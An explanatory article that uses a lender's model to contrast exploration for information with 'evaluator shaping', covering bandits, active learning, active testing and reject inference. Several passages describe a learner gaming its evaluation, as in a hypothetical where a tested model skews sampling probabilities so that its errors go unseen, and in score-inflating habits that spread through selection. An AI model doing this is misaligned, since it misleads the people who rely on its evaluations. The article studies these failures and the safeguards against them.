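# Exploring for information versus shaping the evaluator: learners that influence their own data

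## What can a learner change when its decisions produce its own data?

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. Many of these programs affect the world their data come from, although textbooks usually assume they don't. A navigation app sends drivers down a road and then measures the traffic there, and a hiring tool gets performance records only for the people the company hired. A learner is any system whose later behaviour depends on data it has received. When its own decisions help produce those data, it influences what it will learn next, and sometimes how good its work appears to be. Some of this influence is useful and engineers build it in on purpose, but some lets a system score well without doing its job well. Consumer lending has examples of both.

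### A lender that retrains every month

A company that makes small loans asks each applicant to fill in a form, and the answers (income, existing debts, years in the present job) are the features. If the lender approves the application, it eventually finds out whether the borrower repaid, and that fact is the label. The model is a formula that uses the features to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. To train it, the lender compares its estimates for past borrowers with the labels it knows and adjusts the formula to shrink the gap, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the loss.

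The policy turns an estimate into a decision by approving an applicant if the estimated probability of repayment is above some threshold and rejecting them otherwise. A person, not the training process, chooses the threshold. A sensible choice depends on the reward, the number that comes back after each decision. Suppose every loan is for $1,000, a repaid loan earns $100 in interest, a default loses the whole $1,000, and a rejection earns nothing. The lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) uses a reward of this form. If the applicant repays with probability *p*, approving earns 100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is above zero only when *p* is above about 0.91. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler reward of +1 for a repaid loan and −1 for an unpaid one, which makes the break-even probability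 one half.

At the end of each month the lender adds the newly known labels to its records and trains the model again, which is called retraining. (Real loans take longer than a month to go bad, but the delay changes nothing essential.) The March approvals determine which labels the lender gets, those labels shape the April model, and the April model determines the next approvals. When a system's output comes back as part of its input like this, it is called a feedback loop.

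Judging the model also requires a standard and an evaluator. The standard is whatever turns the learner's behaviour into a score. For this lender, it is year-end book profit, together with a written definition of default. The evaluator is the person, model or program that applies the standard, in this case a small review team. In a real company, the standard and evaluator consist of staff, reporting lines and accounting rules, which the lender's decisions can also affect, though introductory examples tend to treat them as fixed background.

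### Four things the lender's decisions can alter

The lender's most obvious influence is over which applicants' outcomes it observes. Suppose that three of its first 20 loans to newly self-employed people defaulted. The model estimates their chance of repaying at about 85%, which is below the break-even point, so the policy rejects them all. But those defaults may have been bad luck, and the true figure might be 97%. The lender can find out directly only by lending. If the 85% estimate is right, each trial loan loses $65 on average, and 100 of them cost about $6,500. If the true figure is 97%, about three of the 100 borrowers default instead of 15, and the lender learns that it can earn an average of $67 a loan from this group. With 500 such applicants a month, it had been missing out on about $33,500 a month by rejecting them.

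Approving those 100 doubtful applicants is exploration, which means choosing an action partly for the information its outcome will give. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the lender's choice as a dilemma between using clients to improve its risk estimates and treating them according to the estimates it already has. A lender that always does the second follows a greedy policy, which Google's reinforcement-learning glossary defines as always choosing the action with the highest expected return. A greedy lender can correct its estimates after mistaken approvals, because it sees those borrowers default, but not after mistaken rejections, because it never sees whether those applicants would have repaid. Researchers call outcomes that are observed only for accepted cases *selective labels*.

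A learner that controls which outcomes it observes can also inflate its measured accuracy. Say 1,000 people apply for loans and the lender approves only the safest 100, of whom 98 repay. Reviewers who check the model against known outcomes will record an accuracy of 98%. If 300 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the accuracy over all applicants is about 70%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this problem in credit scoring, where tests on approved applicants misstate a model's accuracy for the full pool. The lender has changed which cases are counted but not the formula for accuracy. Because the same approvals supply both the training data and the test data, it is hard to separate learning about the world from altering the standard.

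The second thing that can change is applicants' behaviour. The lender might approve the newly self-employed but charge them 20% interest instead of 10%. More of them then default because the larger payments are harder to meet. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the model's estimate of the risk is too low at first, because the model learned from people on cheaper loans. After retraining, the estimate matches the outcomes that the high rate helped to cause, which Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Simply getting a loan can also affect whether someone defaults. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) allows for an effect in either direction, since the cash may help a borrower through a bad month, while the added debt may push the same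 borrower into default.

Prices also affect who applies. If careful borrowers are the quickest to shop around, a rate increase drives them away first, and the next training set contains a larger share of risky customers. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a lending market with this mechanism. Applicants may also react to the model itself. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who opens several credit lines to improve their features without becoming any more able to repay. Someone who pays down old debts to qualify also improves their features, but does become a better risk. The lender may not be able to tell these two applicants apart from the application form alone.

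The third thing a learner can change is who or what scores it. Approved loans have labels to score the model against, but rejected applications don't, so someone has to judge them. Suppose the review team reads a sample of rejected files each month and marks each rejection as reasonable or not. To save time, the lender prints the model's estimate at the top of every file. After a year of reading the estimates first, the reviewers agree with the model far more often than they used to, so its score has gone up even though the lending is the same. Moving the reviewers under the manager who built the model, or tying their bonuses to loan volume, would be a blunter way to raise the score. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is not binding, calls for the experts who challenge a model to be independent enough to stay objective, and it mentions conflicts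 of interest between the groups that develop models and the groups that validate them. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, which depends less on anyone's opinion.

The fourth thing a learner can change is the scoring rule itself, which determines what counts as an outcome. In lending, for example, people choose what counts as a default. Under the Basel Framework, the international banking standards that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, a borrower is in default when the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely, or when a material payment is more than 90 days late. For consumer loans, national supervisors may extend the 90 days to as many as 180. Suppose our lender has 1,000 loans outstanding, of which 60 are more than 90 days late and 35 of those are more than 180 days late. If it moves its own cut-off from 90 days to 180, its default rate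 falls from 6% to 3.5% without any borrower repaying more.

The lender can get a similar effect one account at a time. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy*, which a council of US bank regulators issued in 2000, gives the example of a borrower who owes $300 a month and pays $150 for six months, and so falls $900, or three full months, behind. If the account is a revolving one, such as a credit card, the lender can "re-age" it, which means returning it to current status without collecting everything due. The account then no longer counts as three months late, though the borrower still owes the $900. According to the policy, loose use of re-aging can "cloud the true performance" of a portfolio. The policy still allows it because a borrower who lost a job and has found another may deserve a fresh start. The borrower should show renewed ability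 to pay, including by making at least three consecutive minimum monthly payments, and the lender can re-age an account no more than once in 12 months and twice in five years. So the change in the default rate does not show whether a change in how a lender counts bad loans is a fair correction or a way of hiding them.

The definition of default, the number of days before a late loan counts as bad, is easy to confuse with the approval threshold because people in the company choose both numbers. The lender can use next year's profit to judge whether raising the approval threshold was a wise change of policy, but raising the number of days changes what next year's figure will mean.

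The working hypothesis is that this difference separates good uses of a learner's influence from bad ones. Approving doubtful applicants to see whether they repay is exploration. Changing the reviewers or the definition of default is evaluator shaping, which means raising the score by changing the standard or the evaluator, intentionally or not. One informal check is to score the new results under the old rules, with the old reviewers. The exploring lender's extra profit remains because it comes from better loans, while the gain from a looser definition of default disappears.

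Applicants' behaviour is the disputed middle case, and the informal check shows why. Suppose the lender sends reminders before each payment is due, and defaults drop. The improvement survives under the old rules, and hardly anyone would object to it. Now suppose the lender makes its service so unpleasant for people with irregular incomes that they stop applying. Those applicants were the hardest to predict, so the model becomes more accurate, and this improvement also survives under the old rules. It would disappear only if the lender had its old applicants back. Lowering prediction error by changing the population in this way is steering. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, regard something similar in news recommendation as a form of cheating, because the algorithm changes the task instead of solving it. They also hold that such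 shifts are not bad in themselves, and give the example of a collision alarm that makes its own predictions wrong by preventing crashes. Fybish and Susnjak report that people who study these effects are similarly split, with some seeing a possible benefit in them and others wanting to counteract them.

Existing classifications of feedback loops do not settle how to separate exploring for information from shaping the evaluator. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types, by whether a decision affects who applies, what the applicants are like, their recorded features, their outcomes, or the data for retraining. The last type corresponds to the lender's control over which outcomes it observes, and the other four to changes in applicants and their behaviour. None of the five covers a decision that changes the scoring rule.

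### Passive and reinforced loops

A second distinction concerns why a distortion lasts. In the earlier example, the model wrongly rates the newly self-employed at 85%, so the policy rejects them, no new labels arrive, and the estimate stays the same for years. Nobody gains from this, and the lender loses good business. This loop is passive, meaning that nothing selects for the distortion and it persists only because nothing corrects it. The high-interest loop can also be passive, but there the labels do arrive and they agree with the model. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", so neither people nor machines have an obvious reason to look for a mistake.

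In a reinforced loop, the distortion raises the score, and some process keeps or copies whatever scores well. Suppose the lender has ten branches, each with its own model and habits for handling late accounts. Each year, head office ranks the branches by default rate and makes the two worst copy the best one's model and habits. One branch happens to re-age accounts very freely, so it ranks first. Two others copy it, and within a few years most branches re-age freely. This can happen without any manager planning it or knowing why the first branch did so well.

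The two kinds of loop need different remedies. Better data can often fix a passive loop, and 100 trial loans would be enough to correct the estimate for the self-employed. More data will not fix the branch contest, because each further year of results gives head office another reason to copy the wrong branch. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes the general point that a biased automated evaluator gives a wrong number when someone uses it once, but leads repeated optimisation in the wrong direction when it becomes the goal.

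In dynamical systems theory, as Pagan and colleagues explain, a reinforcing loop amplifies its inputs, whether or not anyone benefits. If rejected groups get discouraged and stop applying, and the model therefore gets worse at judging them, the loop amplifies an error but is still passive in the sense used here.

The distinction between passive and reinforced loops also differs from the one between exploration and evaluator shaping. Reinforcement can spread either one, since a company that copied its most profitable branch would copy bad bookkeeping as readily as good exploration. Evaluator shaping can also be passive, as when a computer migration resets the lateness counter on every account and nobody notices that the recorded default rate has dropped.

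A passive distortion can become a reinforced one with no change to the model or the standard. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were not there, *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does act on it. Free re-aging would have improved any branch's default rate, so the incentive was present from the first day. Monthly retraining left it hidden, because retraining adjusts only the formula that estimates repayment, not how clerks treat late accounts. The January contest revealed it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways a prediction system could likewise come to use its influence without being trained to, including a built-in search for high-scoring predictions, selection among competing versions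 of the system, and ordinary economic competition.

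## How do active learning and bandit algorithms choose their data?

The lender in the earlier example could test its estimate for the newly self-employed with 100 trial loans. Most lenders are uncertain about many groups and cannot afford to test them all, so they need a way to choose which to test. Active learning deals with cases where a label costs about the same whatever it turns out to be, as when an expert charges a fee to provide it. Bandit algorithms are for choices that bring a gain or loss as well as information, as a loan does.

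### Choosing which cases to label

In pool-based active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of cases and has their features but not their labels. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes the usual procedure. The learner gets labels for a few cases picked at random and fits a model to them. It then uses the model to find the unlabelled case that looks most informative, gets its label, and refits the model, repeating these steps until the budget runs out. Methods differ mainly in how they define "informative".

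Uncertainty sampling picks the cases whose estimated probability of belonging to a class is closest to one half. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used it to sort news headlines into ten topics, the rarest of which covered fewer than one headline in 1,000. A random sample of 500 headlines will often contain no example of a topic that rare. Lewis and Gale started each model with three known examples and added the four most uncertain headlines in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels. Training an equally good model on randomly chosen headlines took up to 500 times as many labels.

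A simple example shows why a learner that chooses its data can need fewer labels. Suppose every applicant has a credit score between 0 and 1, and everyone above some unknown cut-off repays while everyone below it defaults. A label for an applicant at 0.5 shows which half of the interval contains the cut-off. The next label, at 0.25 or 0.75, halves the interval again, and after ten labels the lender knows the cut-off to within 1/1024. A random applicant's label narrows the interval only if their score falls inside it, so the lender would need about a thousand random labels to reach the same precision. In general, a precision of ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only log₂(1/ε) chosen ones, which, as Dasgupta points out, can mean 20 labels instead of a million.

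Some real borrowers above the cut-off default anyway, so a single label no longer rules out half of the interval. Suppose the best possible cut-off still misclassifies a share ν of applicants, and the lender wants to get within ε of that error rate. In the theory Dasgupta surveys, when ε is much smaller than ν, the number of labels needed grows as ν²/ε² for active learning and ν/ε² for random labels. If ν is 10%, active learning needs roughly a tenth as many labels, which is useful but a far smaller saving than when a cut-off separates borrowers perfectly.

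Noise can also lead uncertainty sampling to choose uninformative examples. Suppose a lender estimates a 50% repayment probability for applicants in two groups. It has years of records for the first group, whose members really do have a 50% chance of repaying. It has almost no records for the second and considers repayment rates of 90% and 10% equally likely. Uncertainty sampling treats the groups alike, although another label from the first would teach the lender nothing.

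Expected information gain separates them. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This equals 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the gain as the expected drop in entropy about some unknown quantity θ. For a case *x* with label *y*, that is

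EIG(*x*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *x*, *y*)],

where H is entropy and E is an average over the labels that might come back. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged this into a form that is easier to compute:

EIG(*x*) = H(*y* | *x*) − E[H(*y* | *x*, θ)].

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the part that would remain even if θ were known. For the coin-toss group both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the other group the total is also 1 bit, but only 0.47 bits would remain whichever repayment rate is right, so one label gives about 0.53 bits. The formula also explains the halving strategy in the cut-off example, where a label at 0.5 gives a full bit and a label at 0.9 gives less than half a bit. Houlsby and colleagues also use it to choose which pairs of items to ask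 a person to compare.

The formula's reliability depends on the model it uses, as Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge. If a lender's model treats its current estimate for a group as certain, the calculated gain from lending to that group is zero, however wrong the estimate is.

Dasgupta gives an example in which a learner overlooks a group in this way. The data lie along a line in four clumps that hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases, and the learner must find the best single cut-off. Its first few random labels will probably come from the two large clumps, so its first cut-off lands between them, inside one of the small clumps. It then requests labels only for cases near the cut-off, and never for the other small clump, which it misclassifies. However many more labels it requests, it settles on a rule with a 5% error, although a rule with a 2.5% error exists. This failure can easily happen,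 since ten random labels miss any given 5% clump about 60% of the time. One remedy is to keep track of every cut-off that still fits the labels reasonably well, and to request labels for any case on which those cut-offs differ.

### When every choice has a price

The bandit problem takes its name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees the reward for that arm only. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists lending, parole decisions and drug trials among the real examples. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some features before it chooses, such as the details on an application form.

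The usual measure of failure is regret, which is how much the learner loses by not picking the best option every time. If the best option in round *t* pays *b*ₜ on average and the chosen one pays *m*ₜ on average, the regret after *T* rounds is

*R*(*T*) = Σ (*b*ₜ − *m*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*.

Because these are averages, a sensible loan that happens to default adds no regret. Researchers look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

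The greedy policy, which only exploits, can fail this test after a little bad luck. Suppose a lender earns $250 on each repaid $1,000 loan and loses the $1,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. A new group of applicants repays 90% of the time, which would earn the lender an average of $125 per loan. The lender makes five loans to the group, then approves members only while their observed repayment rate is at least 80%. The probability that two or more of the five default is 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 8%. The observed rate is then at most 60%, so the lender never lends to the group again, and its regret grows by $125 with every applicant it turns away. The total risk of lock-out is higher than 8%, because even if only one of the five defaults, the observed rate is exactly 80%, and a default on the sixth loan would lower it to 67%.

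The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε the learner picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best estimate. If ε is 0.1 and the options are to approve or reject, one in 20 applicants from the locked-out group still gets a loan, and their repayments gradually correct the estimate. But unless ε shrinks over time, the learner keeps making random decisions long after the answer is clear, so the regret still grows in proportion to *T*.

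Upper confidence bounds direct the exploration to options with little data. In the standard version, for rewards between 0 and 1, the learner picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the current round and *n* is the number of times it has tried that option. Say three of the five borrowers repaid, and count rejection as a known option worth 0.8, the break-even rate. For the sixth applicant the bonus is √(2 ln 6 / 5), or about 0.85. The group scores 1.45, well above 0.8, and the lender approves. This optimism is expensive when the bad news is true. If the group really does repay only 60% of the time, the bonus has to fall below 0.2 before the lender stops. By the 1,000th applicant it will have made about 345 such loans and lost about $86,000.

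Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. The learner draws one plausible value at random for each option and picks the option with the highest value. If the lender initially treated all repayment rates as equally likely, then after three repayments and two defaults there is about a 10% probability that the group's true rate is above 80%. The next applicant therefore has about a 10% chance of getting a loan. Each repayment raises that chance and each default lowers it, so the lender keeps testing the group, but less often if the results stay poor.

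All three methods sometimes make decisions that look wrong on current estimates, and here those decisions affect people. A clinic that explores may give a patient the treatment it expects to work less well, for the sake of later patients. Kannan and colleagues cite this objection as one reason real decision systems often don't explore, and they ask how much a purely greedy learner loses. In the worst case it loses a great deal, as the locked-out group shows. They analyze a slightly milder case, in which an adversary picks the features of the options in each round and a little random noise, with standard deviation σ, is then added to every feature.

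How well the greedy learner does depends on whether the options share a formula. If one linear formula gives the average reward of every option, the learner needs no starting data, and with high probability its regret grows roughly as √(*Td*)/σ², where *T* is the number of rounds and *d* is the number of features. Four times as many rounds therefore bring about twice the regret. The random noise provides the exploration, because each choice gives some information about every part of the shared formula. If each option has its own formula, the learner first needs some observations of each one, a "warm start". The number required does not depend on *T*, but without enough of them, regret grows in proportion to *T* in some simple cases.

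This is somewhat reassuring for a lender that scores everyone with a single formula and has varied applicants. It doesn't help the locked-out group, because the lender estimates that group's repayment rate separately, using five loans. The learner in this model also must choose an option every round and sees its reward, while a lender can reject a whole group and see no outcomes.

Low regret can also leave a learner with poor data. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) ran a bandit that used each participant's survey answers to choose which charity to show them. They wanted to show participants charities that suited them and to learn a good rule for matching people to charities later. In simulations based on their pilot data, standard bandit algorithms produced worse final rules than random assignment. Athey and colleagues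 suspect that the algorithms dropped some charities too quickly. They therefore set a minimum probability of showing each charity, lowered it slowly, and let the final rule choose only among charities with enough data. The resulting rule was about 1% better than the one from random assignment, and participants did substantially better during the experiment.

### Correcting for the choice

Data that a learner chooses are not a representative sample, so a simple average of them will give the wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. The lender approves the 800 who look safest, and 40 of them default. It also approves 20 of the other 200 at random, and 6 of those default. The default rate among the 820 borrowers is 46/820, or 5.6%. But each of the 20 randomly chosen borrowers had a one-in-ten chance of approval, so each represents ten applicants. Weighting them accordingly gives an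 estimated 40 + 60 = 100 defaults among all 1,000 applicants, or 10%.

This method, importance weighting, counts each observed case in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. It works because the lender itself set those chances. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) makes the same point about learners that select cases at random with known probabilities. Their selection bias is known exactly, so they can undo it. Beygelzimer and Dasgupta (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a learner on this principle because some earlier methods could miss the best predictor even with unlimited labels.

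The correction makes the estimate noisier. Each default among the 20 trial borrowers moves the estimate by a full percentage point, and chance alone could easily have produced 4 or 8 defaults instead of 6. The correction also fails completely for cases that had no chance of selection. If the lender had rejected all 200, it would have had no outcomes from them to weight and would have had to guess, which is the problem of reject inference.

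Weighting gets slightly more complicated when a learner draws cases one at a time from a fixed pool and never draws the same one twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, showed that plain inverse weights then give the wrong average, and derived weights that give the right one. If the learner will label *M* of *N* cases, and it picked its *m*th case with probability *q*, that case gets the weight

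*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

The resulting estimate is called LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first case picked gets a weight of 0.32 if it was four times as likely as average to be picked, and 3.7 if it was a quarter as likely. If every remaining case is equally likely to be picked at each step, all the weights equal 1.

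Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction improved linear regression but could make neural networks worse. A network with far more adjustable numbers than labels tends to fit its training cases too closely, and the bias in the chosen data happened to counteract that. Leaving training data uncorrected may therefore be sensible, but doing the same with test data is harder to defend, because a test is meant to measure performance on all the cases.

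### Choosing the test as well

Active testing applies these ideas to evaluation. It estimates a finished model's average loss over a large pool of cases when only a few can be labeled. An algorithm picks which cases to label, often using the model's own predictions. Under the working hypothesis, this looks suspicious because a system that helps pick its own test cases seems to be interfering with the standard.

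Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used the method on models that classify text, for instance by whether a film review is positive. They give a few labelled examples to a second, often smaller model, called the surrogate, which then estimates the tested model's loss on each case in the pool. The algorithm draws cases with probability proportional to that estimate, gets their true labels, and averages the losses with the LURE weights. Because this favours cases the model probably gets wrong, an unweighted average would make the model look worse than it is, but the weights make the estimate right on average. Berrada and colleagues report that the estimate was typically 25% to 50% closer to the truth than one from a random test with the same number of labels.

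So the choice of questions changes which cases the evaluator scores, but the evaluator still estimates the average loss over the whole pool. This is the informal check from the lending example, scoring new results under the old rules, applied to a sample. The lender that approved only its 100 safest applicants and reported 98% accuracy could not have corrected that figure this way, because it gave the other 900 no chance of a loan. On this evidence, active testing is exploration, and a learner's influence over its own test is not enough to count as evaluator shaping.

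Being right on average is a weak guarantee, though, if the model under test can set the sampling probabilities. Suppose a model gets 100 cases wrong in a pool of 1,000, a true error rate of 10%. It can tell which cases these are, and it arranges for each draw to have only a 0.1% chance of picking one of them. In a test of ten draws, with repeats allowed to keep the arithmetic simple, there is a 99% chance of finding no errors and estimating the error rate as zero. Nearly all the remaining tests turn up one error, which is given a weight of 100, so the estimate is 1,000%. The average over many tests is still exactly 10%, but almost anyone who runs the test once will wrongly conclude that the model is perfect, even though the standard for judging its answers hasn't changed.

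The published experiments don't suggest that any model has done this on purpose, but a poor surrogate can cause a milder version by accident. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried LURE on models that write out full answers and found it no better than random testing on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to cases where the surrogate was confident and the tested model was not. Such cases rarely came up, but when they did, their large weights dominated the estimate. Random testing beat LURE in the image-classification experiments in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), probably for a similar reason.

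One safeguard is to give every case a minimum probability of being drawn. If a tenth of the draws are uniformly random, no case can get a weight above about 10. Liu and colleagues weight groups of questions rather than individual ones. They have the surrogate answer each question ten times, sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning, and label a random sample from each group, taking more labels from groups where they expect results to vary more. The final estimate weights each group by its size, much as the lender did with its 800 safe and 200 doubtful applicants. In their main comparison, this cut the average squared error by up to 28% relative to random testing. Across their experiments, it reached the same precision with 22.9% fewer labels on average.

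Active testing comes closer to changing the standard when a surrogate model's predictions replace missing labels. Some methods use the surrogate to label every case in the pool and average the resulting losses. The score then depends partly on the surrogate's mistakes, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues warn that this bias becomes more of a problem as the labelling budget grows. Their own method also uses predictions, but without changing the target. It predicts a loss for every case and finds the gap between each prediction and the pool's average predicted loss. It then subtracts a multiple of that gap from the case's true loss. The gaps add up to zero over the whole pool, so with a fixed multiple the subtraction cannot shift the estimate on average, however bad the predictions are. If the predictions are good, the adjusted losses vary less and fewer labels are needed. In tests with up to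 500 labels, this method generally beat random testing, LURE and the filled-in labels, although the filled-in labels sometimes did better when there were very few real ones.

Weights cannot correct wrong labels either. Berrada and colleagues had one clear failure, on a set of film reviews, and traced it to labeling mistakes. The algorithm favored cases where the tested model would have a high loss, and in many of those the model was right and the label was wrong. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses solved the problem, but only 67% of them had wrong labels, so the model really had done badly on about 45 of the removed reviews. Removing such cases is harmless when diagnosing a failed experiment, but doing it routinely would drop a model's worst errors from its own test, and no weighting of the remaining cases would bring them back.

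## What can a lender learn about applicants it would have rejected?

Importance weighting can correct for a lender's choices only if every kind of applicant had some chance of a loan. A lender with a fixed approval threshold never lends to applicants below it, so it has their applications but no repayment records. This is called the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives examples from outside lending. Judges learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release the defendant, and doctors learn the final diagnosis only for patients they send for a test.

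Lenders have two ways to fill the gap, which discussions of the problem often conflate. Reject inference uses data the lender already has to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Experimental approval means lending to some of the applicants the lender would otherwise reject and observing whether they repay. Only experimental approval produces new repayment outcomes, so only it counts as exploration. Some lenders do something in between by looking up a rejected applicant's credit-bureau score or record on an earlier loan. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) includes this under reject inference. It can provide new information about the applicant, but it doesn't show how they would have repaid the loan the lender refused.

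### Why the reason for a rejection matters

How well a lender can guess the missing outcomes depends on how it made its decisions. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, use a standard distinction from statistics. Let *x* stand for the features on the form, *y* for the outcome, and *a* for whether the lender approved the loan. Outcomes are *missing at random* if

P(*a* | *x*, *y*) = P(*a* | *x*).

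Outcomes are *missing at random* if, among applicants with identical forms, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. Despite the name, the decisions need not be random. A lender that always follows a score calculated from the form meets this condition. Outcomes are *missing not at random* if something not on the form affects both the decision and repayment.

Suppose 100 applicants submit identical forms, but a loan officer discovers that 20 of them have court judgments for unpaid debts, which the form does not record. The officer rejects those 20. Of the 80 who get loans, 72 repay, so the model learns a repayment rate of 90% for this kind of form. If only half of the rejected 20 would have repaid, the true rate is 82%. Further loans will not correct the estimate, because the officer removes the riskiest applicants every time. The same bias can arise when a privacy rule stops a lender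 from using a feature that its previous model relied on. The lender usually can't tell from its records whether its estimate is biased in this way, because the records lack the factor that would show it.

Outcomes that are missing at random can still be hard to predict. Under a fixed threshold, no approved applicant has the same application data as a rejected one, so the lender has to assume that the pattern above the threshold continues below it. Logistic regression fits a smooth curve and can extend the pattern correctly if the same curve holds on both sides. Models built from decision trees are often more accurate in credit scoring, but Kozodoi and colleagues point out that these models cannot extrapolate beyond the feature values in their training data.

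### Four ways to guess

Reweighting is a form of importance weighting that makes the approved borrowers resemble the whole applicant pool. If people with low incomes are 40% of applicants but only 20% of borrowers, each low-income borrower gets a weight of 2 in training, and every other borrower gets a weight of 0.75. The method uses only features from the form, so it cannot correct for the court judgments.

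Parceling adds rejected applicants to the training data with invented outcomes. The lender sorts them into bands by estimated risk and, within each band, marks some at random as defaults. Suppose 20% of approved borrowers in a band defaulted, and the lender believes that rejected applicants with similar scores are one and a half times as risky. It then marks 30% of the rejected applicants in that band as defaults. This can work even when outcomes are missing not at random, provided the multiplier is right, but the lender has to set the multiplier by judgement.

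The Heckman model, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, is meant to estimate the effect of factors missing from the application form. It has one equation for approval and another for default, each with a random term for those factors. If an applicant with a weak form got a loan anyway, the loan officer may have known something good about them. The model estimates how strongly such unrecorded reasons for approval are correlated with repayment. In the two-step version, the lender first estimates each applicant's chance of approval, then uses it to calculate a correction for the default equation. The standard version assumes that the random terms follow a normal distribution.

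In self-labelling, which researchers call self-learning or self-training, the model's predictions stand in for the missing outcomes. The lender trains the model on approved loans, uses it to score the rejected applicants, and picks those with the most extreme scores. The lender labels each one as repaid or defaulted, as the model predicts, then retrains the model on the enlarged data and repeats the process.

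Marking rejected applicants as defaults because a model predicts they would default can reinforce the model's errors. Suppose a lender has approved only three newly self-employed applicants, and all three defaulted. The model rates the rest of the group as very risky, so the lender rejects 200 of them and marks them as defaults. It then retrains the model on 203 records from the group, all marked as defaults, though only three people defaulted. Since the rejected applicants have no loans to repay, the lender never sees repayments that could correct the model. The retrained model predicts default for the group with more confidence, and may extend the pattern to other people with irregular incomes.

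Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version called bias-aware self-learning. It first discards the rejected applicants who differ most from past borrowers, because the model's guesses about them are least reliable, and those who are most similar, because they add little. A simple logistic regression then labels some of the remaining applicants, and a more powerful model trains on the result. The procedure labels more applicants as defaulters than as repayers, because rejected applicants are probably riskier. It stops when the estimated performance no longer improves, and it deliberately leaves much of the bias in place. In simulations, adding a few carefully chosen applicants improved the model, but trying to label everyone added so many errors that the model got worse.

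### A test on loans approved at random

Most studies of reject inference test their methods only on approved loans, so they don't show how well the methods work on applicants the lender would have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues had data that included some of these applicants. It came from the online lender Monedo and covered 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain, with 2,409 features each. Monedo had approved 39,579 of them in the usual way, rejected 18,047, and approved another 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have turned down. In the random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three consecutive months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way.

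They trained a model with each method and tested it on the random loans, using two measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The bad rate is the share of defaulters among the applicants the model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

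| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | .6676 | .3141 |
| Ignore them | .7984 | .2388 |
| Two-step Heckman model | .8034 | .2381 |
| Parceling | .8038 | .2396 |
| Reweighting | .8040 | .2346 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .8166 | .2211 |

Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter did far more harm than ignoring them, because it trains the new model to copy the old model's rejections, including the mistaken ones. The established methods made little difference. Bias-aware self-learning did best, with about 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans than ignoring the rejected applicants. The results come from one lender and were reported by the people who designed bias-aware self-learning, but the random test sample makes them more convincing than most.

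The Heckman model may have done poorly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so they could seldom depend on reasons missing from the application form. In a simulation where staff overrode some of the scoring model's decisions for such reasons, the Heckman model beat bias-aware self-learning when staff overrode more than 20% of decisions. It did very badly when they overrode few.

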